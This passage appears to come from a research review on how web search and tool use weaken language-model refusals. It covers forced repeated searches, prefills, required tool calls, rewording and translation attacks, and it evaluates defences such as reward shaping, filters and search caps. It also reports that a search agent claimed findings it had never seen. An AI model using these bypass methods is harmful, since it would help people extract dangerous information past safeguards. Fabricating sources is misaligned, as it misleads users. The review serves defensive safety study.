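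Better retrieval did not make the agent less safe either. A third version, with improved queries, found 49.7% of the relevant documents on a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary four-round agent, and its safety scores were often slightly better. If the harm had come mainly from retrieved documents, finding more relevant ones might have made the agent less safe. But the benchmark measured how well it found documents for harmless claims, not how well it found dangerous information.

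An and colleagues found a more gradual effect. A single document changed some models' behavior considerably, and the models tended to become more harmful as the number of documents rose, even though almost all of the documents were safe. The effect of relevant text may therefore accumulate to some extent, with the first document usually mattering most.

Unrelated text did not have this effect. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant page with one on a different subject, average harm fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The replacement pages covered three other harmful subjects, and some contained instructions, but instructions for one crime evidently did not make the models more likely to help with another. All five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were also safest with unrelated documents.

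These findings count against two explanations for the harm from ten searches. If the length of the results were enough to cause it, unrelated pages should also have increased harm. If harmful text weakened refusal in general, as in a many-shot jailbreak, the pages about other crimes should have had some effect. Both explanations could still apply to larger amounts of text.

### Refusals, safe answers and missing information

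Refusal rates can exaggerate the harm that search does, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. Yu and colleagues measured both refusal and safety on a set of 200 harmful prompts called XSTest. Their judge was Prometheus 2, the same model that graded the main study. These are the results for four open models without retrieval and with one of the two web-search agents:

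| | Refusal rate, no retrieval | Refusal rate, web search | Safety (1 to 5), no retrieval | Safety (1 to 5), web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 96% | 55% | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Llama 3B | 98% | 88% | 4.96 | 4.88 |
| Gemma 4B | 98% | 78% | 4.93 | 4.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 79% | 4.81 | 4.57 |

In every model, the safety score fell less than half as much as the refusal rate, measured as a share of the full scale. For Qwen, the refusal rate fell 41 points and the safety score fell 0.77, about 19% of the range of its 1-to-5 scale. Many of the responses that were no longer refusals must have been fairly harmless.

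The refusal rate also depended heavily on the program around the model. Qwen refused 82% of the same prompts with the other web-search agent, compared with 55% with the first. Both agents searched the web, but their instructions and procedures differed. Some of the decline that the researchers attribute to retrieval may therefore come from instructions to search and summarize, a possible cause they also suggest.

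They go further in their abstract, stating that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models, which have been modified to remove their ability to refuse. That is mostly true of their questions about social bias. On harmful requests, every Wikipedia and web agent in the main comparison refused at least as often as the uncensored version of the same model, but a separate Llama agent with a different retrieval method refused less often.

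Indira Saravanan and Fraser divided responses more finely. They distinguished refusals because the request was harmful from refusals because the documents did not contain the answer. They also identified safe compliance, such as explaining how to protect a network when the user has asked how to break into one, which was fairly common. Refusals for missing information became more frequent with documents on the subject and more frequent still with unrelated ones, which helps explain why unrelated documents looked so safe.

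A model that refuses because it lacks information may comply when a later search finds the answer, so this kind of refusal is weak protection. An and colleagues found a related problem with Gemma-7B. It looked safe when given retrieved documents, but it also declined to answer 22.2% of harmless questions, far more than any other model tested, so it appeared safe partly because it failed to use the documents.

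On the main study's refusal score, a response that declines because the search found nothing can get the same high grade as one that declines because the request is harmful. The only source was an old copy of Wikipedia, so some of the refusals that remained after forced searches may have been of the first, weaker kind. Sorting the existing responses by the reason for refusal would show how many were, without any new attacks.

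## Evidence from commercial and more capable systems

No published test of forced repeated search on a current commercial model is known, though one may exist. The main study's models have 3 to 32 billion parameters, so only related experiments can indicate how far its results apply to the systems people use in late 2026. In these experiments, commercial models have some of the weaknesses the attack exploits, but usually to a smaller degree. With tools, the newest model tested refuses plainly harmful requests much more reliably than slightly older models do. The ten-search attack also depends on prefilling the model's response, which Anthropic no longer lets developers do with its main models.

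### Commercial models that read a web page

Nawal and colleagues also repeated parts of their web-page experiment on six commercial models. The table shows how much harm rose with a page that opposed the harmful act, compared with no page, and how much commitment bias (fetching the page after the harmful request instead of a turn earlier) added. Both are changes on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Opposing page, copyright requests left out | Opposing page, copyright requests included | Commitment bias |
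|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.07 | −0.30 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | −0.36 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.18 | −0.37 |

With the copyright requests excluded, opposing pages made all six models more harmful, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, which refused nearly everything even without a page. Claude's average without a page was 1.00, which means it refused every time. Requests about breaking into computers were the only category in which all six models became more harmful, by 0.10 to 0.94 points.

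Nawal and colleagues leave out copyright because its opposing pages are partly off the subject, discussing enforcement rather than the work the user wants. That is a fair reason, but they compare their results with an average rise of 0.45 points in the open models, and that average includes copyright. The middle column of the table is calculated from their category scores, with equal weight for all five categories, including copyright. On that basis, three of the six models became safer with an opposing page.

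The evidence for commitment bias is also limited. Five of the six models gave more harmful answers when the fetch came after the request, but the increase was clear in only two. The share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 11.7% for Claude and from 8.5% to 17.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number of clearly harmful answers differed by only two to four requests. For DeepSeek-V3, the share fell just as clearly, from 32.7% to 23.1%, and the researchers do not explain why.

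All six models are now old, as OpenAI has since reached GPT-6 and Anthropic has reached Claude 5.5. The two Claude results come from different versions, 3.5 Sonnet for the opposing pages and 3.7 Sonnet for commitment bias. The experiment shows that commercial training did not remove these effects in 2024 and 2025, but not how large they are today.

### Deciding to search and answering afterwards

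A search-enabled model can stop a harmful request at two points. It can decline to search, or it can search and then refuse to help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured these two decisions separately in ten models. They used 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly helped with the harmful act, and let the model decide whether to fetch it. These are the results for eight of the models with requests in English:

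| | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Fetched and answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 40.0% | about 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 40.2% | 77.3% | about 31% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.1% | 34.7% | about 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 34.1% | 77.2% | about 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | about 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | about 22% |
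| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | about 29% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The rates are high partly because every page was helpful to the user and 80 of the requests concerned copyright.

The two Claude models gave harmful answers at similar overall rates, about 9% for Haiku 4.5 and 11% for Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 usually declined to fetch the page, while Sonnet 4 fetched it for about half of the requests and then mostly refused to help. A forced search prevents a model from declining to fetch but still lets it refuse afterward, so it should matter more for a model like Haiku 4.5. If each model had to fetch every page and its answers were harmful as often as they were after the fetches it chose to make, the overall rate would rise to about 44% for Haiku 4.5 and 21% for Sonnet 4. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model is likely to refuse more firmly on the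 requests for which it declined to fetch.

The commercial models screened requests when deciding whether to fetch a page. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests to summarize it, compared with 39.1% of harmful requests. When the requests were in Igbo, the rate for harmless ones was still about 95%, but the rate for harmful ones rose to 73.3%. Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 77.4% of the harmful requests in Igbo, and 79.9% of its answers after fetching were harmful.

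The models' decision about whether to answer did not make up for their earlier failure to refuse to fetch the page. Among requests for which they fetched the page in both English and another language, harmful answers were 19 to 39 percentage points more common in the other language, so the increase was not only due to the models fetching pages for a different set of requests. However, translation can weaken refusal at both decisions, so these results do not show what a forced search would do in English.

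In the same study, small models may have looked safer than they are partly because many of their harmless answers came from inability rather than refusal. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and only 40.0% of their harmless answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either cited language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer. A more capable model is less protected by such failures.

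Commercial models searched less often when they had no address to fetch. In their earlier study, Nawal and colleagues told models to consult the web about a harmful request but left the tool optional. Qwen-2.5-7B used it for 64.5% of the requests, compared with 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.2% for DeepSeek-V3, under 10% for both Gemini models and 1.4% for o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash used it for 8.1%, compared with 39.5% in the later study, so supplying an address or changing the instructions can greatly affect how often a model uses the tool.

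### Newer models with tools

A model's size does not reliably protect it when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful tasks that come with software tools for carrying them out. They compared how often each model refused in ordinary conversation and when told to act through the tools:

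| | Refusal in conversation | Refusal when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |

Refusal fell less in the larger model than in the smaller one in the Llama family, but more in the Qwen and Gemma families. Making the tools available lowered refusal by 6 to 39 points even when the models were asked for an ordinary reply. The models still represented internally how harmful the requests were, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful before they refused to act on it. This resembles the main study's finding that Qwen seems to represent whether to refuse separately from what to search for.

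This experiment tested tools built for the harmful tasks, not search. In the main study, the search-trained models were free to search but still refused almost every harmful request unless they were forced to search first. A general search tool may therefore weaken refusal less than a tool designed for the task. The experiment also used a judge model to detect compliance in conversation but checked for the relevant tool call when tools were available, so the two columns are not fully comparable.

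Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested much newer models. They placed four GPT models inside five agent frameworks for scientific research, which supply instructions, tools and a procedure for working in several steps. They then submitted 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and counted a request as successful if any of the three answers was harmful. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model outside the framework:

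| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With 50 requests, a change of two percentage points amounts to one request. The large changes are all increases, and they shrink with each newer model until they disappear in GPT-6-Luna. The DrugAgent framework raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% but made no difference to GPT-6-Luna's. This is the best available sign that current models may resist attacks that worked on earlier ones, although the four models may differ in ways other than age.

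A framework could also make a model safer. Putting requests in the past tense is a known way of weakening refusal, but CACTUS reduced the success rate of such requests by 6 to 14 points for all four models.

GPT-6-Luna did less well against an automated attacker that kept rewording its request in response to the model's answers. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests outside an agent framework and 8% to 30% inside one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. A model that refuses a direct request inside an agent framework can therefore still be much more vulnerable to repeated rewording there than outside one. Lee and colleagues did not separate the effects of instructions, tools and repeated steps, so the results do not show whether repeated tool calls caused the increase.

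Studies of dedicated research and search systems support the same conclusion. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) reports that research agents built on open models comply with harmful requests more often than the same models do alone. *When Search Goes Wrong* (2026) reports that models with web search can be led to cite unsafe pages, even when their answers appear safe.

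### Long chains of searches

Ten searches in a row is ordinary for more capable agents. *DeepStress* allowed agents up to 100 searches for each harmless question. Even when every document was reliable, GPT-5-mini used all 100 searches in 32.0% of its runs at high reasoning effort, compared with 2.0% at medium effort and none at low effort. When the documents came from obviously untrustworthy sites, the figure at high effort rose to 62.7%.

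GPT-5-mini is a small, older model, so these counts may not match those of current products. They still show that a system can reach ten searches without a prefill because the question is hard and the model is set to work at length. Someone who wanted a long chain of searches from such a system might only need to get past its first refusal.

Ten searches may not be as harmful for these agents as for the models in the main study. GPT-5-mini could reason after every search and stop at any point, while forced repeated search prevents both. A model trained on long chains of searches may also be less affected by ten sets of results than a model trained on two or four.

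One comparison in the same study suggests that reasoning helps limit searching. DR-Tulu, an open research model with 8 billion parameters, used up its 100 searches in 1.0% of runs with reliable documents. When the researchers' program closed each passage of reasoning as soon as the model opened it, the figure rose to 21.1%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 59.8% to 55.1%. Forced repeated search cuts out reasoning in a similar way. DeepStress did not test whether cutting out reasoning also affects refusal.

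### What providers allow

The revised version of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* describes prefilling as a feature that closed providers offer. This is now largely out of date for Anthropic, whose Opus and Sonnet models have returned an error in response to a prefill since version 4.6. The newer Fable and Mythos models do the same.

Requiring a tool call can partly replace a prefill, and Anthropic has restricted this too. The current version of Albert's guide states that Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the requirement, while Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject it. Anthropic's *Define tools* adds that Claude Mythos Preview also rejects it.

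The guide also shows how much private reasoning the requirement removes. When a tool for recording sentiment was optional, Haiku 5.5 used 159 tokens to consider whether a cheerful message called for it and decided against using it. It used no reasoning tokens when the tool was required.

A required call is still weaker than the main study's attack. The model must search, but it chooses the query and can search for something harmless. A required call also does not insert the marker for a final answer, so the model can refuse once the results arrive. Researchers could use the setting to test repeated required searches on a commercial model, which would be closer to forced repeated search than any experiment published so far.

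For models that reject a required tool call, Anthropic recommends asking the model in the prompt to use the tool. The model can then refuse, but it may still search before refusing. In the main study, an instruction to search once reduced Qwen's safety about as much as a prefill did. Blocking prefills therefore does more to prevent forced repeated searches than to prevent a single requested search.

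Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial products may have additional safety layers that they did not test, some of which may address the weakness they found. A provider could check a request before it reaches the model, or check each query before it reaches the search engine. However, Lee and colleagues show that a model's good results when tested alone can fail to hold once it is given instructions and tools. A developer's published refusal scores are therefore informative about forced search only if the developer ran the tests with search on and with the same safety layers that users encounter.

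## Trials of defences

Of the defences described here, only a training penalty from Yang and colleagues was tested against a forced first search, and none was tested against ten forced searches. In the other trials the model could refuse before it searched, so a good result may depend on the opening refusal that a forced search removes. Safety training and checks on the finished answer reduced harm the most. Blocking harmful queries or removing harmful pages did little, because models can write harmful answers from memory.

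### Rewarding safe queries

Ordinary search training rewards only correct answers. SafeSearch, a method from Zhan and colleagues, adds harmful requests to the training and rewards the model for handling them safely. The training set combined 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 harmful requests, many disguised to get past refusal. A judge model (GPT-OSS-20B) assessed whether the final answer to each harmful request was safe. Unsafe answers lost 1.5 points, while safe ones earned from 1 point for a bare refusal to 4 for a full but harmless answer, which encouraged the model to give useful responses.

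The judge also labeled every query. A safe query earned 1.0 and an unsafe one cost 3.5, with each query counting 0.9 times as much as the one before it:

$$R_{\text{query}}=\sum_{t}0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t),\qquad v(q_t)=\begin{cases}+1.0 & \text{if safe}\\ -3.5 & \text{if unsafe}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent writes two unsafe queries and then a safe one. Its total is

$$-3.5-3.15+0.81=-5.84.$$

The researchers allowed at most three searches. Within that limit, one harmful query always makes the total negative, so an agent cannot make up for it with harmless ones. If the formula covered ten searches, nine harmless queries would outweigh a harmful first one, giving a total of about +2.0.

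The query reward is also small compared with the reward for the answer. A weight of 0.01 reduces the −5.84 to about −0.06, while the penalty for an unsafe answer is 1.5. The query reward can still influence training because the algorithm applies it at the end of each query, which ties it more closely to that query than a reward at the end of the whole response.

On StrongREJECT, ordinary search training left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a harmful rate of 36.3%. SafeSearch lowered the rate to 3.3%.

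The study's abstract, as published at the language-processing conference EACL, reports a reduction in harm of over 70%. In a revision, Zhan and colleagues report a reduction of over 90%, but only for the 7B model. The average reduction across three collections of requests, calculated from the published rates, is 84% for the 7B model, 62% for the 3B model and 71% for both together. The 3B model's harmful rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT, but only from 88.6% to 48.9% on disguised requests, although the training used requests of that kind.

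GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so the models may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade the 7B agents, and its results are probably more reliable than either headline figure. By its grading, safety training cut the harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 40.6% to 5.9%, which is still a reduction of 85%. Accuracy stayed at 54.9% on one benchmark and rose slightly on two others.

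The gain in helpfulness is less certain. On the scale from 1 to 4, the average helpfulness of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 2.24 to 2.62 when scored by GPT-OSS-20B, but stayed at 2.04 when scored by Claude. The agent's refusal rate on 300 harmless prompts that look harmful also rose, from 1.0% to 12.1%, though some of those refusals included useful alternatives. Without the helpfulness reward, the rate was 27.3%.

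### Safety through searching less

To see what each reward contributed, Zhan and colleagues trained versions of the 7B agent without some of them. These are the published results on StrongREJECT:

| Rewards in training | Harmful rate | Requests on which it searched | Helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 68.6% | 2.24 |
| Also safe answers | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.83 |
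| Also safe answers and safe queries | 6.3% | 19.9% | 1.95 |
| Also safe and helpful answers | 9.5% | 27.9% | 2.36 |
| All of these (SafeSearch) | 3.3% | 4.9% | 2.62 |

Agents that searched less on harmful requests were less harmful. An agent rewarded for safe answers, but not for helpfulness or queries, almost stopped searching on these requests and often declined them. Adding the query reward made this agent more harmful, probably because it earned points for safe queries and so searched more. The query reward reduced harm only when combined with the helpfulness reward, where it lowered the harmful rate from 9.5% to 3.3%. This reduction does not seem to depend on the exact weight of the query reward, since every weight the researchers tried gave less harm than leaving the reward out.

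Much of SafeSearch's success may therefore come from not searching, and forcing a search would undo that benefit. In the study's example, the SafeSearch agent refuses first and then searches for ways to combat the harmful practice. Qwen lost this kind of safe diversion in the main study when its response had to begin with a search.

The query reward could still help under a forced search if it taught the agent to write safer queries. But once an agent rarely searches on harmful requests, its training includes few queries for those requests, a gap similar to the one left by refusal training. Starting some training responses with a search marker would be one way to fill this gap. Zhan and colleagues did not test this or any other forced search.

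### Penalizing a harmful direction

The defense in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* needs only harmless questions for its training. It relies on the direction in the model's activations that the researchers had found to influence how harmful a query is. During search training, a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model reads each response up to the marker that opens a search. The program measures how far the copy's activations point in the harmful direction and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

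$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \hat h\cdot \hat d\,\big)$$

Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for a correct answer, *ĥ* represents the activations, *d̂* represents the harmful direction, and λ is a weight that the researchers set to 16. The penalty is zero for activations that point away from the harmful direction.

Even harmless questions sometimes led to a penalty. Over the whole training, about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. For a correct answer worth 1.0, a projection of that size leaves

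$$1.0-16\times 0.04=0.36.$$

A penalty this large cut the share of positive projections in Qwen from about 65% in the first 25 steps of training to less than 1% by step 50.

The researchers then forced a search and compared the resulting models with the instruction-tuned models under the same attack:

| | Instruction-tuned | Search-trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal score | 75.3 | 74.0 |
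| Qwen, answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen, search safety | 37.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama, refusal score | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama, answer safety | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama, search safety | 22.5 | 24.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalty restores the safety of the instruction-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This is fair, but those models are themselves unsafe once a search is forced. Llama's score of 24.8 corresponds to queries that would typically find a lot of harmful information. Qwen's queries scored 39.7, compared with 72.3 for the ordinary search-trained model when it searched Wikipedia and nobody interfered. The penalty seems to remove the harm that search training adds, but not the larger harm from the trigger.

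Search training had barely worsened refusals and answers under a forced search, so there was also little to restore in them. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from queries.

To test whether the harmful direction mattered, the researchers repeated the training with a random direction, and the queries became no safer. This is a weak control because none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection on the random direction, so the model never received a penalty. The researchers suggest that harmless queries fall on the negative side of any random direction. That cannot be right, because reversing the direction would make those projections positive. A fair control would use an unrelated direction that triggered penalties about as often as the harmful one.

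It is also not fully clear how the penalty changes the queries. The frozen copy's input ends at the search marker, so it doesn't include the query. Two responses with the same text before the marker get the same penalty, even if one continues with a harmful query and the other with a harmless one. The training must therefore work through the text before a search, but the models wrote safer queries even when the attack left no room for such text.

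Training Qwen on 8,000 harmful requests as well as the harmless questions made it no safer than training on the harmless questions alone. Training only on 32,000 harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, did not teach Qwen to search safely at all. The model avoided the penalty either by no longer searching or by sending the search engine the placeholder word "query".

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the kind of attack that revealed the weakness. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the penalty might find a way around it. They also did not report how the penalized models behave during ten forced searches.

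### Filters on queries and pages

A filter runs outside the model, so a prefill cannot disable it. A service can check the user's request, each search query, each retrieved page and the final answer before passing it on. But someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave the filters out.

Zhan and colleagues tried filtering queries and pages on the agents that had ordinary search training. One filter skipped the search whenever a query was unsafe, and the other removed unsafe documents from the results:

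| Harmful rate on StrongREJECT | No filter | Unsafe queries blocked | Unsafe documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 63.5% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.3% | 31.1% | 35.2% |

Blocking queries helped somewhat, but removing documents made almost no difference, perhaps partly because the agents searched an old copy of Wikipedia, which has few dangerous documents to remove. The document filter might help more on the open web, where it could remove documents that contain the harmful answer. Such documents did the most harm in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

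Nawal and colleagues found that a page on the same subject as a harmful request can be enough to weaken refusal, and the model then supplies the harmful details from memory. Even a safety warning can have this effect, and a filter that looks for dangerous content will let it through. Removing every page on the subject would avoid the problem, but it would also make search useless for journalists, students and anyone else with a good reason to ask.

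The same researchers tested how often Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, would flag the pages in their collection. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it. Overall, it let through about three-quarters of the 1,498 pages.

Shortening the pages didn't solve the problem either. Across six models, 22.2% of responses were harmful with no page and 46.9% with a full page. Replacing the page with a 400-word summary lowered the share to 38.9%, and keeping only the passages most relevant to the request lowered it to 45.4%. With summaries, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less harmful than with no page, but Qwen-2.5-7B still gave harmful responses 59.2% of the time. Both methods keep the subject of the page, and selecting the most relevant passages may even concentrate it.

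In normal use, a query filter misses many harmful answers because they involve no harmful query. When the search is forced, the first query is nearly always the request itself, which should be easy to recognize. But if the filter only skips the search, the model continues a response that no longer opens with a refusal, which can be enough to make the answer unsafe. A filter that ended the response at the first harmful query would avoid this, but it would sometimes cut off a legitimate user.

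### Filters on requests and answers

A check on the request may be more useful than either of these filters. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard the request alone, the page alone, or both together. They then replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the same page, and added a set of ordinary trivia questions. The table shows how often the filter labeled the text unsafe:

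| What the filter saw | Harmful request (577) | Neutral request, same pages (577) | Trivia question (488) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 97.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Page only | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Request and page | 86.1% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

The filter caught the largest share of harmful requests when it was given only the request. Adding the page lowered that share by 11 points. Because trivia questions are easy to recognize as harmless, this test does not show how often the filter would block legitimate questions about crime or weapons.

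A forced search leaves the request unchanged, so a request filter should work as well against one search or ten as it does without an attack. The narrower queries in a long chain are more like the neutral instruction in this test, because each one can look innocent on its own. A query filter would probably work better if it also received the original request. It would still be less reliable if the user disguised the request, and the filter's performance on plainly harmful requests doesn't show how much less.

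A filter on the finished answer has the advantage that it doesn't matter whether the harm came from a page or from the model's memory. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the responses of eight models and counted each flagged response as a refusal:

| How the page reached the model | Harmful before filter | Harmful after filter | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
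| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetched after the harmful request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Fetched one turn before the request | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

The filter removed about nine-tenths of the harmful responses when the model had fetched a page after the request. It did much better than the filters on queries and pages, although the studies used different models and measures.

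Every request in this test was harmful, so each false positive was a harmless response, such as safety advice, to a harmful request. Losing these responses is a drawback, but a smaller one than losing answers to ordinary questions, and the test does not measure how often the filter would block those answers. The filter's input also included the harmful request, which may have made it more likely to flag harmless responses.

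A better judge might make fewer mistakes. When Zhan and colleagues compared judges with human labels, a newer and larger version of Llama Guard matched the labels only 78.1% of the time, well below the rates for GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.

No trial tested an output filter on answers that followed a forced search. Such a filter would probably catch many of the harmful ones, since it works independently of the model. It would not stop the harmful queries, because the model would already have sent them to the search engine.

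### Fetching in a separate turn

To counter commitment bias, Nawal and colleagues propose a defence called DEFER. The model fetches the page in one turn, without being told what the user wants, and receives the request in the next.

This removed about a quarter of the increase in harm that fetching a page had caused. Combining it with the output filter reduced the remaining harmful responses from 5.1% to 4.3%.

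The method did not make the models less useful. On 94 trivia questions, each with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer, seven models answered 85.0% correctly on average when they fetched the page first, compared with 68.5% when they fetched it and answered in one turn. One possible reason is that once the model had the page, it only had to answer the question.

DEFER suits a product where the user supplies a link or a document. It is harder to apply to search, because the model needs the request to know what to search for. A system could approximate DEFER by having one model run the searches and pass the results to a second, which would start a new response to the request. The second model could open with a refusal even if someone had forced the first to search ten times. But it would still receive pages on the harmful subject, which can weaken refusal on their own. None of these studies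 tested this arrangement.

### Search tools that refuse

A filter could tell the model that the search tool has refused, instead of silently skipping the search. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studies how models react to such a refusal. The study used harmless factual questions and removed their answers from the search index, so the right response was to admit not knowing. A search tool normally returns its closest matches even when none of them helps. In the experiment, the tool instead returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

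These are averages over 257 questions from one collection and 300 from another:

| | Admitted not knowing, ordinary results | Admitted not knowing, tool refused | Searches, ordinary results | Searches, tool refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.2 | 4.7 |
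| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The Search-R1 result is the most relevant to forced search. The agent, a 7B Qwen-2.5 model trained with the method that the main study follows, responded to refusals by searching more and then answering anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after refusals, its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. If a search-trained model treats a refused harmful query the same way, refusing the query would lead to more searches and an answer from memory. That would fit the small benefit Zhan and colleagues got from blocking queries.

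Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering, but often because they could answer from memory. They gave a correct answer without any supporting passage for 39% of the questions. Answering harmless questions from memory does not suggest that they would do the same with harmful ones.

The wording of the refusal mattered considerably. Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 admitted not knowing in an average of 21% of responses with ordinary results, 70% with an empty list, 76% with the explanation, and 89% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". A warning above ordinary results raised the average only to 24%. The models mostly used the passages despite the warning, so a warning label on harmful search results may also have little effect.

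These results concern missing information, and refusing a search on safety grounds could have a different effect. The refusal might remind the model that the request is harmful, which could help it decline, or the model might just reword the query, as the most effective message in the experiment encouraged it to do. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test harmful queries or forced searches.

### Limiting the number of searches

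The most direct defense against ten forced searches is to cap the number of searches below ten. The program around the model can enforce the cap, so on a hosted service neither a prefill nor an instruction could bypass it. Zhan and colleagues used a fixed cap of three searches, Chandradevan and colleagues used eight, and *DeepStress* used 100. Yang and colleagues limited the number of searches only as a training setting. None of these studies varied the cap to see how it affected harm.

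The comparison of one forced search with ten suggests that a cap of one search might prevent the further decline in answer safety over the next nine, but not the decline that the first search causes. The cap would also prevent the model from answering questions that need several steps.

The effect of a cap of three or five searches is harder to predict. If Llama's early harmful searches are enough to produce harmful answers, as Yang and colleagues argue, a cap of five would do little to protect that model. If the harmful answers come mostly from the missing reasoning or the forced ending, limiting the number of searches may be the wrong approach, and a service could do more by making sure the model can reason and refuse after each set of results.

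A low cap would hamper research agents, some of which make dozens of searches on a hard question. A service could interfere with them less by lowering the cap only after a filter flags the request or one of the queries. To find out whether this is worthwhile, researchers would need to force the model to make two, three, five and ten searches on the same requests, and measure the safety of the final answer separately from that of the queries.
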